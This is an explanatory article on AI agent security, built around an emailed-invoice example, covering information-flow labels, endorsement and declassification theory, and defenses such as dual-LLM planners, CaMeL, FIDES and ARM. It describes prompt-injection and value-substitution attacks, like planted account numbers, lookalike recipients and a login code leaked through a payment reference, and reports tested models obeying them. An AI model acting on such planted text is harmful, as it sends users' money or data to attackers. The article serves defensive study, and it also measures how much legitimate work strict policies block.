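# Declassification in AI agent security: raising the trust level of a value after a check

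## Why an agent must sometimes trust a value it read from an untrusted source

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things like read email, open files, run commands and make payments. Much of what it reads comes from people its user has no reason to trust, and that material often contains a value the agent needs for its next step. A trusted component can check the value and change its status from untrusted to trusted, after which the agent may act on it. Many papers on agent security call this step "declassification", though the stricter term is "endorsement".

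Suppose a user asks her agent to pay the 480-euro invoice that a supplier has emailed. Her request specifies the amount and the supplier, but the account number appears only in the email. Anyone can send an email, and an attacker who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can send one from the supplier's real address. So the agent must either refuse or send 480 euros to an account number that an attacker may have supplied.

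### What an attacker can put in the email

In a prompt injection, the attacker puts text in data the agent reads, and the model obeys it as if it were an instruction. For example, a line at the foot of the invoice might tell the agent to forward the user's last ten messages to an outside address. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the fault as a mismatch of authority, since the instructions influence the agent although their source has no right to direct it. This happens because the model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of tokens, and as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, nothing at the source separates instructions from information. Operating systems solved a similar problem by making regions of memory either writable or executable, never both, but nobody has an equivalent for a model's context that provably works.

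The attacker can also leave out the instruction and just change the account number. A model that never mistook data for instructions would still be vulnerable to this. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) built 78 test tasks in which the planted text replaces the value the task needs with its own, such as a malicious copy of a code repository, a lookalike recipient or a wrong version number. Against an agent with no protective architecture, the attack succeeded at least once in three runs on 43.6% of the tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, and on 38.5% in a single run with GPT-5.6-Luna. They also ran ten of their hardest tasks, drawn from several suites, through Anthropic's computer-use interface with its safety classifiers on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 failed on two tasks, both times by sending a sales report to an impersonator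 whose address resembled a colleague's. Ten tasks are too few to rank the models, but these failures closely resemble the invoice example.

### Labels that can only fall

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, treats prompt injection as a problem of information flow, for which there are long-established methods. Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them through every computation and checks them before an action. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about adding the technique to GitHub Copilot CLI and the Microsoft Agent Framework, explains how this works in an agent. Each item gets a label when the agent takes it in, anything the agent derives from it inherits the label, and a policy engine checks the labels before each tool call, without input from the model. A sink is the place where a value finally has an effect, such as a tool call, a file write or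 a payment.

Two kinds of label matter. A confidentiality label marks who may learn a piece of data. An integrity label marks how much trust its sources deserve. *APPA* (2026) writes the pair as (R, t), with R the set of permitted readers and t the trust level, and gives the rule for combining two items:

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

The readers intersect. If Alex and Priya may read one email, and Alex and Marco another, then only Alex may read a reply that draws on both, and the agent must not send that reply to Marco on its own (the example is Microsoft's). The trust level drops to the lower of the two. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, uses five levels, from the bottom up: tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, the user's input, system instructions. On that scale a payment order that the agent composes from the user's request and the supplier's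 email gets

min(user input, untrusted tool output) = untrusted tool output,

however trustworthy the user is.

The minimum is strict because nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of a model's input shaped a given output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. The rule also closes a loophole. If a summary of an email could carry a better label than the email, an attacker's text could gain trust just by being summarised. *SPA* (2026) states that a summary of a low-integrity email is itself low-integrity, and that processing never increases integrity.

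But a minimum can only stay the same or fall. Once the agent has read the invoice email into its working context, the context is untrusted, and so is everything the model produces from it until the session ends. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the end state as label explosion, in which every item has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured how label checks affect a plain agent, a single model that sees everything. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The checks reduced the number of successful planted attacks from 152 to zero. In runs without an attacker, they also reduced the share of banking tasks completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0% and office tasks from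 75.0% to 37.0%. The share of travel tasks completed hardly changed, because many of the travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer model might avoid some unnecessary reading of untrusted data. But the checks would still block it when the task itself requires an untrusted file. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a document and act on it, and after reading the document the agent may no longer schedule a transaction.

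### Splitting the model in two

A well-known defense keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. Simon Willison proposed it in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) summarizes the pattern as a privileged model that has the tools but never receives untrusted data, and a quarantined model that processes the untrusted data but has no tools. The privileged model, which is the planner, requests a value from the quarantined model and receives a sealed variable, which it can pass along by name without reading the contents. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES build on this split, which follows Kenneth Biba's rule from the 1970s that a high-integrity component must not read low-integrity data.

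For the invoice the planner might write:

1. Fetch the supplier's latest invoice email.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the account number and store the answer in a variable.
3. Pay 480 euros to the account in that variable.

The planner wrote these steps without reading the email, so no text in the email can alter them. This protects the choice of action, but the account number is still untrusted. The quarantined model's answer inherits the email's label, and the variable that stores the answer still has that label when the agent uses it in the payment.

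Whether an agent can pay a supplier using account details from an email depends on its security policy. Costa and colleagues discuss a strict policy, which allows a consequential call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted, and a looser one, which requires only that the decision to make the call came from trusted inputs. Neither lets the user pay her supplier safely, because the strict policy blocks the payment even if the supplier is honest, and the looser one allows payment to whatever account the email contained.

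The same problem arises in tasks that don't involve invoices. Seip and colleagues give the example of a user who wants "a Python package that prints colored output to the terminal", where the agent finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post. The name carries the post's label, so the planner may not read or install it. They argue that strict isolation makes every task that depends on untrusted data impossible by construction, and that it would rule out most realistic tasks for a computer-using agent. "Most" is their judgement, and they offer no survey of real usage to support it, but the banking figures are consistent with it.

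Asking the user each time works, and is often the right thing to do, but it does not remove the need to raise a label. When the user looks at the account number and clicks "approve", an untrusted value goes into a payment because a person has checked it. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, treats the user's confirmation as this kind of endorsement. Any design that allows the invoice to be paid therefore needs some way to raise a label.

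### Endorsement and declassification

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) distinguishes two computer security terms for moving a label against the permitted direction. Declassification lowers the confidentiality of information, so that more people may learn it. Endorsement treats information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. The paper groups both under "downgrading", which can be confusing because endorsement raises trust. The term refers to making the policy on the data less strict.

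Both exist for the same practical reason. The cleanest security condition, noninterference, forbids secrets from having any influence on public outputs, and untrusted inputs from having any influence on trusted ones. Hardly any useful program satisfies it. A password checker has to reveal whether a guess was right, and that answer leaks a little about the password, so the program must declassify it. An agent that pays an emailed invoice has to let the email influence a payment, so something must endorse the account number. Cecchetti and colleagues note that once a system permits either operation the original guarantee is gone, and the work lies in finding a weaker one that still means something. (Robust declassification, which keeps an attacker from influencing what a system releases, is one such guarantee.)

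The two operations are independent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a small formal language for agent programs, includes tiny test programs for its endorse operation. In one test, endorsing a value marked untrusted removes the mark, while in another, a secret password is still secret after it is endorsed. In the same way, endorsing the supplier's account number makes it fit to use in a payment but gives nobody new permission to read the user's mail.

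Papers on agents use "declassification" and "endorsement" inconsistently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines them separately, and Seip and colleagues call endorsement the integrity dual of declassification. But Chinaei uses "declassification" for a stage that upgrades a value's trust, and Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, uses "declassifier" for trusted code that turns a checked value from attacker-writable text into one that a specific field of a tool call may accept. Both mean endorsement, the term used from here on. The endorser is the trusted component that performs it, and the validator is the part of the endorser that decides whether a value passes.

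### What a valid account number proves

Suppose the agent's developer adds a validator for account numbers. European invoices usually give an IBAN, an international format that consists of a country code, two check digits, and then the domestic bank and account number. The validator moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a two-digit number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11 and so on) and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1. For the specimen number DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00, dividing 370400440532013000131489 by 97 leaves a remainder of 1.

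This catches typing errors but not attackers, because anyone can calculate the check digits from the rest of the number. The calculation puts 00 in their place, takes the remainder (9 for the specimen), and subtracts it from 98, which gives 89. An attacker doesn't even need to do this, since his bank gave him an account number with correct check digits when he opened his account. A number that passes the check is well formed, but it may still belong to the attacker, who would then receive the payment.

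Santos-Grueiro points out that a schema checks the names and types in a tool call, but a well-formed call can still carry unauthorized values. The 78 substitution tasks exploit the same gap. The planted value has the same type as the legitimate one, so it passes any type check.

Authenticating the sender helps, but it is not enough either. A valid signature on the email would show that it came from the supplier's domain, but an intruder in the supplier's mailbox can also send signed mail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that an authenticated origin might justify a more lenient label in some cases, but warns that authentication must not confer trust automatically, because origin does not establish safety or correctness.

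### The problem ARM leaves open

Chinaei's April 2026 paper describes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a layer between an agent and its tools that rules on every call using a graph of where each piece of data came from. A call inherits the lowest trust level of any data it descends from. Chinaei calls this propagation "monotone by design" and values it for being simple, deterministic and easy to audit. He also concedes that it gives a worst-case bound on where data came from without assessing the content, and that this shifts the burden onto whoever labels data when it enters.

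Finer labels partly reduce that burden. ARM can label the fields of a structured record separately, so a payment system's own supplier ID could have a higher trust level than a free-text note in the same record. This helps only if the person integrating the tool supplies those labels. It doesn't help with an account number in the body of an email, because no label above "untrusted" would be accurate there.

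In section 9.3, under the heading of trust assignment and declassification, Chinaei turns to what ARM lacks. Real workflows, he writes, may need a trusted validator or sanitisation stage that upgrades a value's trust after an explicit check. Doing this safely is difficult because that component must sit outside the model's trust boundary and resist manipulation. As a promising direction he suggests treating the upgrade as an auditable capability, bound to specific values or transformations and never granted globally. (A capability is an unforgeable token whose possession authorises a specific action; his inspiration is Macaroons, a token design from 2014.)

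Each of these conditions rules out something a developer might try with the invoice. A validator outside the model's trust boundary cannot be a second language model that reads the email and judges whether the account looks right, because the email could influence that model too. Resistance to manipulation is harder to define, but it must cover the facts the validator relies on as well as its code. An attacker who can add a line such as "our bank details have changed" to the record the validator consults does not need to break the validator. Binding the grant to a value means that the approval covers only this account number, perhaps only for this payment of 480 euros, and does not make the supplier's emails trustworthy in general. Binding it to a transformation means approving a fixed procedure, such as looking up the supplier's account in the company's own ledger, and trusting the result.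 If the grant is auditable, someone can later find out which check allowed the payment and what it compared.

Chinaei's ARM has no operation that raises a label, and all three attack scenarios in his evaluation test whether ARM blocks a call it should block.

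## The formal conditions for raising trust safely

Chinaei's requirement that an upgrade should resist manipulation has a more precise form in older research on ordinary programs, which also have to act on untrusted input. Over about forty years, that research went from a rule for business record-keeping to conditions that a compiler can check. Agent designs now borrow from it. The LLMbda Calculus, for example, has its own endorse operation.

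### Certified procedures

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a paper comparing military computer security, which centres on keeping secrets, with the needs of businesses, which are mainly to prevent fraud and error in their records. Researchers met that October in response, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* covers the meeting.

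The Clark-Wilson model divides data into two kinds. Constrained data items are the records whose correctness the business depends on, such as a ledger. Unconstrained data items are everything else, including whatever arrives from outside. Only approved programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained data. If a procedure takes unconstrained input, it must either produce valid constrained data or reject the input, for every possible input value. Someone must certify that the procedure meets this requirement before anyone may run it.

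This rule is demanding because it covers "every possible value". In the invoice case, the procedure that carries the account number from the unconstrained email to the constrained payment order has to behave properly even if an attacker picked the number after reading the procedure's code. It is hard to see how anyone could certify a language model's judgement to that standard.

In Clark and Wilson's model, the machine ensures that only certified procedures operate on the ledger, while people verify that those procedures are correct. The later work automates part of that verification.

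### Four questions about a release

Most of that work started from declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification* (2009), sort its many definitions by what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the program it happens and when it happens.

"What" is the easiest to write down. Suppose a program turns a secret whole number m into a public output s(m), and the policy allows it to reveal whether m is odd or even and nothing more. The program complies if, for all m and n,

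m mod 2 = n mod 2 ⟹ s(m) = s(n)

so two secrets of the same parity always look alike from outside.

A policy that covers only one of the questions can fail on another. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may log at most four digits of a customer's card number per purchase. An attacker who controls which four are logged can choose different digits with each purchase until he has them all, because the policy limits what the shop releases but not who chooses it. The question of "when" matters in a sale of information, where the seller's program should reveal the secret only after the payment has gone through.

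The same questions apply to endorsement, which Sabelfeld and Sands treat as the integrity counterpart of declassification. For the invoice, "what" is only the account number, not the rest of the email, "where" is a particular step of the agent's plan, and "when" is after a check has succeeded. The formal conditions below mostly concern "who", meaning how much an attacker can influence the step.

### Robust declassification

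Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers defined robust declassification in 2001. A passive attacker only watches what a program makes public, while an active attacker also changes whatever data he can write to. Declassification is robust if an active attacker learns no more than a passive one.

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, show a program of one line that fails:

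p := u × s

Here s is secret, p is public, and u starts at 0, but the attacker may overwrite it. A passive attacker sees p = 0 and learns nothing about s, but an active attacker can set u to 1 and read s from p.

Cecchetti and colleagues restate the definition as a comparison of four runs, one for each combination of two possible secrets and two possible attacks. If both secrets give the same public output under one attack, they must also give the same public output under the other. With the secrets 3 and 7, the program outputs 0 for both when u = 0, but outputs 3 and 7 when u = 1, so it fails this condition.

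A compiler can enforce robustness by allowing declassification only where untrusted data has influenced neither the information being released nor the decision to release it. A password checker breaks this rule because the answer it releases depends on a guess that may come from an attacker, so the program must endorse the guess first. Before 2017, the languages that enforced robust declassification put no limit on how secret an endorsed value could be, which Cecchetti and colleagues found to be a security flaw.

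### Transparent endorsement

The main example is a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob, run by an auctioneer they both trust. Alice submits her bid. The auctioneer endorses it, which stops her from changing it later on her own, and passes it on in a form nobody can read unless both Alice and Bob agree to release it. Bob then submits his bid under the same restriction. The auctioneer endorses that bid too, then opens both.

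Suppose Alice bids 500. Bob cannot read her bid, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one". When the auctioneer opens the bids, Bob has bid 501 and wins.

Bob can compute with a number he cannot see, and the same thing happens in real systems. Some encryption schemes let a person alter the message inside a ciphertext in a predictable way without decrypting it. Kanniwadi and Myers, who call this mauling, also mention a Unix process that can blank out the first page of a file it may write to but not read.

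The auctioneer mistakenly treated Bob's bid as something Bob had come up with himself. Transparent endorsement prevents this by letting a program endorse a value only if the party who supplied it could have read it. The name comes from the idea that such a value contains nothing its supplier didn't already know.

The same mistake can let someone log in without a password. If the checker labels the guess as secret, faulty or malicious code can pass the stored password itself as the guess, and the two match. The fix in both cases is to label the attacker-supplied value as less secret. If the label on the guess allows the guesser to read it, the stored password can't flow into it.

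### The typing conditions

Cecchetti and colleagues built these requirements into a small programming language. Before a program runs, the language's type checker rejects any declassify or endorse operation that breaks one.

The labels name parties instead of levels. Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues (2021), in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization*, explain the notation. Each label ℓ has a confidentiality part, written here as C(ℓ), and an integrity part, I(ℓ). If C(ℓ) is A, it takes Alice's authority to learn the value. If I(ℓ) is A, it takes Alice's authority to influence it. A∧B stands for the combined authority of Alice and Bob, and A∨B for the authority of either one. The remaining symbols are these:

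- ℓ′ is the label before the operation and ℓ the label after it.
- x ⊑ y means that information may flow from x to y, which requires y to be at least as secret as x and no more trusted.
- x ⊔ y is the label of something that depends on both x and y. For confidentiality it takes the authority of both parties (∧), for integrity that of either (∨). This is the party-based version of APPA's rule that readers intersect and trust falls to the minimum.
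- pc, the program-counter label, describes whatever caused the program to reach this line. Inside an "if" that tests untrusted data, pc is untrusted.
- ∇ turns a confidentiality label into an integrity label that names the same parties, and Δ does the reverse.

A program may **endorse** a value from ℓ′ to ℓ if

C(ℓ′) = C(ℓ)
pc ⊑ ℓ
I(ℓ′) ⊑ I(ℓ) ⊔ ∇(C(ℓ′ ⊔ pc))

The equality stops an endorsement from also declassifying. The condition on pc requires that whatever led the program to this line is at least as trusted as the new label, so an attacker cannot trigger an endorsement. It also prevents a secret from affecting whether the endorsement happens when the result would reveal the secret. The last line, the transparency condition, uses ∇ to convert the authority needed to read the value or the context into a required level of integrity. Roughly, anyone who could have written the value must also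 have had the authority to read it.

The conditions to **declassify** a value mirror these:

I(ℓ′) = I(ℓ)
pc ⊑ ℓ
C(ℓ′) ⊑ C(ℓ) ⊔ Δ(I(ℓ′ ⊔ pc))

The last line enforces robustness by requiring that the released information not be too secret for anyone who could have influenced it or the decision to release it.

In the faulty auction, Bob's bid has integrity B and confidentiality A∧B, and the auctioneer wants to raise its integrity to A∧B. The transparency condition becomes

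B ⊑ (A∧B) ⊔ ∇(A∧B) = A∧B

For integrity labels, this would require Bob alone to be at least as trusted as Alice and Bob together. He isn't, so the type checker rejects the program.

The repair gives each bid only its own bidder's confidentiality label. Bob's bid now has confidentiality B, and the condition reads

B ⊑ (A∧B) ⊔ ∇(B) = (A∧B)∨B = B

which holds. And Bob can no longer submit "Alice's bid plus one", because her bid has confidentiality A, and information labelled A may not flow into a variable labelled B. As Kanniwadi and Myers remark, the stricter label had made the program less secure.

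### Nonmalleable information flow

Cecchetti and colleagues can guarantee robust declassification only for programs that contain no endorse operations, and transparent endorsement only for programs that contain no declassify operations. Neither guarantee covers a password checker, which contains both and whose endorsed guess is supposed to influence what it releases.

The combined condition, nonmalleable information flow, compares runs only up to each downgrade. If two attacks have so far produced the same endorsed values, they must have the same power over the next release. Likewise, if two secrets have so far led to the same released values, they must give the attacker the same power over the next endorsement. Every program that passes the type checker satisfies this condition, and such programs can still both declassify and endorse data. A further theorem shows that a program can do neither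 to data that is both secret from the attacker and under his influence, so that data stays secret and untrusted.

They also added the rules to Flame, a Haskell library. The compiler rejected the faulty auction code and accepted the repaired version. They also adapted a small web application for shared memos so that its password check obeyed the rules. These programs are small, but they show that a working compiler can apply the conditions.

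Endorsement is still risky under this condition, because an endorsed value may influence later releases. If an endorser had approved the lookalike address that Claude Sonnet 5 sent a sales report to, nonmalleable information flow would have allowed that address to determine who received the report.

### Endorsing a value only after a test

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic had dealt with the password checker differently in 2006. Their condition, qualified robustness, lets an attacker influence a release only through values that the program explicitly endorses. The definition treats an endorsed expression as if it could take any value, so nothing the attacker achieves by choosing that value violates the condition.

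This is a generous allowance, because real programs rarely want to endorse just any value. They want to run a database query only if it has passed a filter, or to accept a new password only from someone who knows the old one. Aslan Askarov and Myers proposed checked endorsement for this in 2010. It joins the test and the endorsement in a single statement, and the value is trusted only inside the branch where the test has succeeded. For the invoice it might look like this:

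```
endorse account if account is in the supplier ledger
  then pay 480 euros to account
  else stop
```

In the "else" branch, the account number is as untrusted as before. A plain endorse does not tie the raised label to any test, so a programmer can delete the test, or move the payment above it, and the program will still type-check.

The test's outcome depends on the account number, which may have been chosen by the attacker, who could therefore influence which branch runs. Under the 2017 rules, pc would then be untrusted inside the "then" branch, and an ordinary endorse there would fail the condition on pc. The program therefore has to endorse both the account number and the result of the test.

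If an attacker can add his own account to the ledger, the test succeeds, and the typing conditions let the program endorse the result. Robust endorsement prevents this by requiring that the attacker can influence neither the check nor what the value is compared with.

### Judging a program by a weaker attacker

Myers co-wrote the papers that introduced robust declassification, qualified robustness, checked endorsement and nonmalleable information flow. In the 2026 paper, he and Suraaj Kanniwadi criticize the later definitions. They object that the 2017 definition depends on how a program is written as well as on what it does, because it refers to endorse and declassify events in the record of each run.

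They change the faulty auction so that it always returns 0, which means Bob gains nothing from copying Alice's bid. But the endorse events are still in the record, so the program is insecure under the 2017 definition, although no outside observer could tell it apart from one that just returns 0. The definition doesn't distinguish between the presence of an endorsement and an attacker's success in exploiting it. It also fails semantic consistency, one of the sanity checks that Sabelfeld and Sands propose for such definitions. Under this check, programs that behave identically should get the same verdict.

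They object too to the special treatment of "inept" attackers. Consider

if s then p := u₁ else p := 1 − u₂

where s is secret, p is public, and the attacker controls u₁ and u₂, which both start at 0. Someone who leaves them alone sees 1 or 0 and learns s. An attacker who sets u₁ to 1 sees 1 in both cases and learns nothing. The simple four-run comparison would call this program insecure, because the two secrets look alike under one attack and different under another. Yet the attacker has only managed to learn less than he would have by doing nothing. Cecchetti and colleagues exclude such attacks with a six-part definition of irrelevant inputs.

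Kanniwadi and Myers replace all this with the real-ideal paradigm, a method from cryptography. It compares the real attacker with an imaginary, weaker one:

∀A_real ∃A_ideal : ⟦p | A_real⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A_ideal⟧

The condition is that for every real attacker on program p, there is an ideal attacker who produces equivalent behaviour. Behaviour includes the program's trusted outputs and whatever the attacker leaks. Suppose a real attacker can read a variable that always contains 42. An ideal attacker who cannot read anything can still output 42, so the program has leaked nothing. If the variable held a secret, the ideal attacker could not output its value.

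Each security property then amounts to a limit on the ideal attacker:

| Property | May the ideal attacker change data? | May he read public data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | No | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | Only by supplying values of his own | No |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Only by supplying values of his own | Yes |

The phrase "values of his own" excludes mauling, so the ideal Bob may bid 501 but not "Alice's bid plus one". These definitions never mention endorse or declassify events. They also need no special clause for inept attackers, because an equally inept ideal attacker can imitate a real one.

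Kanniwadi and Myers prove that any real attacker on a well-typed program is equivalent to one who can act only at the downgrades, by supplying a value when an endorse statement runs or reading the result when a declassify statement runs. This is the most useful result for someone reviewing a program, because they only have to consider those statements to know what an attacker could do. Programmers had long relied on this informally. The proof is about 5,000 lines long, and the Rocq proof assistant has checked it.

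The proof covers only deterministic programs, and it does not account for anything an attacker might learn from whether a program finishes. It also assumes that the attacker's powers and the trust between parties stay fixed from the start of a run, so it would not cover an intruder who gets into the supplier's mailbox halfway through an agent's session.

### The conditions applied to the invoice

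An agent that pays the emailed invoice cannot satisfy robust declassification in its real-ideal form, because anyone who changes the account number changes the payment order, which is a trusted output. An attacker who only watches could not have the same effect. The realistic target is nonmalleable information flow. If P is the paying user, S is the supplier, and the agent has authenticated the supplier's email, the endorsement should raise the account number's integrity from S to P.

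The condition on pc determines which component may order the endorsement. A single model that has read the email may not raise a label to P, because its decisions inherit the email's integrity. In the dual-LLM design, the planner writes the endorsement step before the email is opened, so the pc at that step has integrity P and the condition holds.

The transparency condition depends on how the agent labels the mailbox. A cautious developer might mark all mail as readable only by the user. Then the account number has confidentiality P, and the condition becomes

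S ⊑ P ⊔ ∇(P) = P

which fails, because the supplier does not have the user's authority. The developer has to record that the supplier can read his own email too, which gives the number the confidentiality label P∨S:

S ⊑ P ⊔ ∇(P∨S) = P∨S

If the agent cannot tell who sent the email, anyone might have written the number, so the condition allows the endorsement only if anyone may read the number.

Suppose a malicious supplier's email asks the quarantined model to copy a login code from another message into the payment reference. The supplier has never seen the code, but an endorser that only checks for six digits would approve it, and the code would then appear on the supplier's bank statement. The typing conditions reject this endorsement because the reference now depends on both messages. Its confidentiality is (P∨S)∧P, which simplifies to P, so the supplier could not have read it. For the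 same reason, the planner should give the quarantined model only the supplier's email when asking for the account number. Otherwise even a correct account number gets the label P, and the agent cannot endorse it.

But an intruder in the supplier's mailbox can satisfy all these conditions. He writes his own account number into the invoice and can read what he wrote. The planner decided on the endorsement before the email arrived, and no secret has influenced the number. So the type checker accepts the program, and the 480 euros go to the intruder.

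The conditions restrict who can influence an endorsement, but they do not require the endorsed value to be correct. A program that endorses every account number it receives can pass the type checker as easily as one that looks each number up. Clark and Wilson left the judgment of correctness to the person who certifies the procedure, who would have to know how to tell whether an account number belongs to the supplier.

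## Keeping the value untrusted or releasing only a narrow answer

If nobody can specify how to tell the supplier's account number from an intruder's, it may be safest to have no endorser. The agent can still read the email, summarise it and show the user the number, but the number stays untrusted and never reaches the payment tool. A less strict approach lets the planner receive an answer drawn from the email, but only one from a short list, such as "yes" or "no".

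### The case for never raising a label

Kanniwadi and Myers proved that an attacker on a well-typed program can act only where the program endorses or declassifies something. If the program never endorses anything, the attacker therefore cannot affect a trusted output. There is also no validator to fool, no ledger to tamper with, and no judgement about account numbers to certify.

This protection also holds if the model falls for an attack. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, four recent models resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's standard Slack attacks with no policy in force. The researchers then simulated the worst case by changing the agent so that whenever a model received planted text, the attacker's text became its whole prompt and the model carried it out. Over seven runs of the 105 attacks, the agents without policies resisted between 425 (Claude Opus 4.7) and 621 (GPT-5.4) of 735. With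 policies on, every model's agent resisted all 735. The simulation is artificial, but the researchers had some reason for it, since OpenAI's automated attack system consistently got past GPT-5.5's defenses.

A developer can sometimes design an agent so that it doesn't need the untrusted value. The same researchers built an agent that compiles bibliographies. Its file-writing function accepts only entries of a type called `Trusted`, and the only way to get one is to fetch a record from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. These records are trusted on arrival, so no value's trust level has to be raised. The agent can search, sort and filter them, but it cannot write an entry of its own. Over 100 tasks it produced 925 citations, none with a wrong author, year or DOI, while an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

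The equivalent for the invoice is a payment tool that accepts only account numbers fetched from the company's own supplier ledger, so it never uses the number in the email. This works for suppliers the company has paid before, but for a new supplier the email may be the only source of the number.

### Passing a value along without reading it

CaMeL and FIDES, which both separate the planner from a quarantined model, let an agent use a value that the planner never sees. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, whose planner writes the whole program before the agent reads any data, so the data cannot change the program. According to *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls for agents, CaMeL derives permissions from the user's trusted request and enforces policies on both the steps and the movement of data between them.

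FIDES, from Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time and hides only what it has to:

1. The planner calls a tool, such as one that reads the mailbox.
2. The system compares the label of each field in the result with the label of the planner's context.
3. If a field would make the context less trusted, the system stores it in memory and gives the planner a name for it, such as `#read_emails_0.body#`. The planner sees the other fields as plain text.
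4. The planner may use that name as an argument in a later tool call.
5. The system replaces the name with the stored content, which still has its original label, and checks the call against the policy.

An opaque variable lets the planner refer to an untrusted value by name without reading it. For example, the planner might see when an email arrived and which authenticated address sent it, but not the body. Because the planner has read nothing untrusted, its context is still labeled trusted and it can keep calling tools.

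This is enough for any task in which the planner would make the same calls whatever the data contained. Costa and colleagues give the example of sending the top three emails to a colleague on Slack, where the planner passes the variable holding the emails from one tool to the other. If the user wants a summary instead, the quarantined model writes it into a second variable and the planner sends that. But a planner that cannot read a variable cannot check the emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event only if it finds one. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right calls depended on the data, and found that they did in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks.

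Hiding untrusted text from the planner is a strong defense against planted instructions. Costa and colleagues tested a stripped-down planner that could pass variables along but not open them or ask about their contents. Even with all policy checks off, none of the planted attacks succeeded, while 152 succeeded against a plain agent. The full FIDES planner, which can open variables, let 21 attacks through without policy checks.

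These results don't show that a payment would reach the right account, because the policy for sending money in these tests was the looser kind, which ignores the labels on a call's arguments.

On the most cautious view, any argument that could do harm if it were wrong therefore needs a stricter policy. For messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body. For payments, the account number would have to be trusted too, and under that policy the agent could prepare the payment but not make it.

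### ARM's one-way labels

Chinaei's ARM applies the same caution to an ordinary agent, without a second model or hidden variables. It gives each call the lowest trust level among the call's sources in ARM's graph, and by default refuses any call below "trusted tool output". In one of his scenarios, an email asks for a wire transfer, a formatting tool rewrites the text, and the agent tries to send the result to the finance department. ARM traces the text back to the email and blocks the message. It would block the invoice payment for the same reason, even if the account number were correct.

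The rule is reliable only if the graph records where data came from. If a call has no recorded data behind it, Chinaei's definition gives the call the highest trust level, that of system instructions. So if the model retypes the account number and the software fails to record that it came from the email, the number counts as fully trusted although no component endorsed it.

ARM also accounts for what an attacker could learn from a refusal. A model that is refused access to a password file can still infer that the file exists and tell someone. ARM therefore links each refused call to the next call and blocks that one as well. Chinaei accepts that this will stop some harmless calls. Read literally, his published algorithm would block every later call, because each refusal is linked to the call after it and nothing ends the chain. He did not measure how often ARM blocks legitimate work.

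### What the caution costs

Costa and colleagues did measure the cost for their designs. These are the percentages of AgentDojo tasks completed without an attacker present, using OpenAI's o1 model:

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no policy checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Plain agent, policy checks on | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| Variables the planner cannot open, policy checks on | 26.0 | 4.0 | 33.8 | 17.1 |
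| Full FIDES, policy checks on | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Agents complete the fewest tasks when the planner can never open variables. With GPT-4o, this design completed 44% of travel tasks, partly because the planner sometimes recommended the right hotel by luck, without having seen any ratings. Full FIDES recovers much of the loss because its planner can query the quarantined model and, where the policy permits, open a variable. It still completes far fewer banking and Slack tasks than an unprotected agent.

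o1 is an old model by now, so one might hope that the cost has since disappeared. The figures in *Language-Based Agent Control* suggest otherwise. Its system, TypeGuard (called ELBA in the evaluation), has the agent write Haskell programs and runs only those that pass the type checker. The policy for the Slack tests lowers a model's privileges to those of the data's source whenever the model reads untrusted data. Of the 21 Slack tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18 without policies and 10 with them, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 16 to 9, GPT-5.4 from 16 to 10, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 14 to 8.

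Across the four models, the number of completed tasks fell from 64 to 37. Each model tried only 21 tasks, once each, so the differences between models mean little, but all four lost a large share. CaMeL lost more in the same tests. TypeGuard is also fairly permissive for this approach, since a model that has read untrusted data may still call tools within its reduced privileges. The researchers attribute the loss to policies that also block legitimate behaviour. They think such a defense is still worth having as a conservative filter, because it catches every violation of the policy it enforces.

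### Releasing a narrow answer

Many of the lost tasks need only a small piece of information from the untrusted data. To find out whether three emails contain a meeting request, the planner needs one word. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to release such an answer as follows:

1. The planner fetches the emails, and the system hides them in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and specifies that the answer must be a Boolean, meaning true or false.
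3. Constrained decoding enforces this. As the quarantined model generates its answer, the software rules out every token that would break the required format.
4. The system stores the answer in a new variable, with a label that records both "untrusted" and "Boolean".
5. The planner opens this variable and reads "true".
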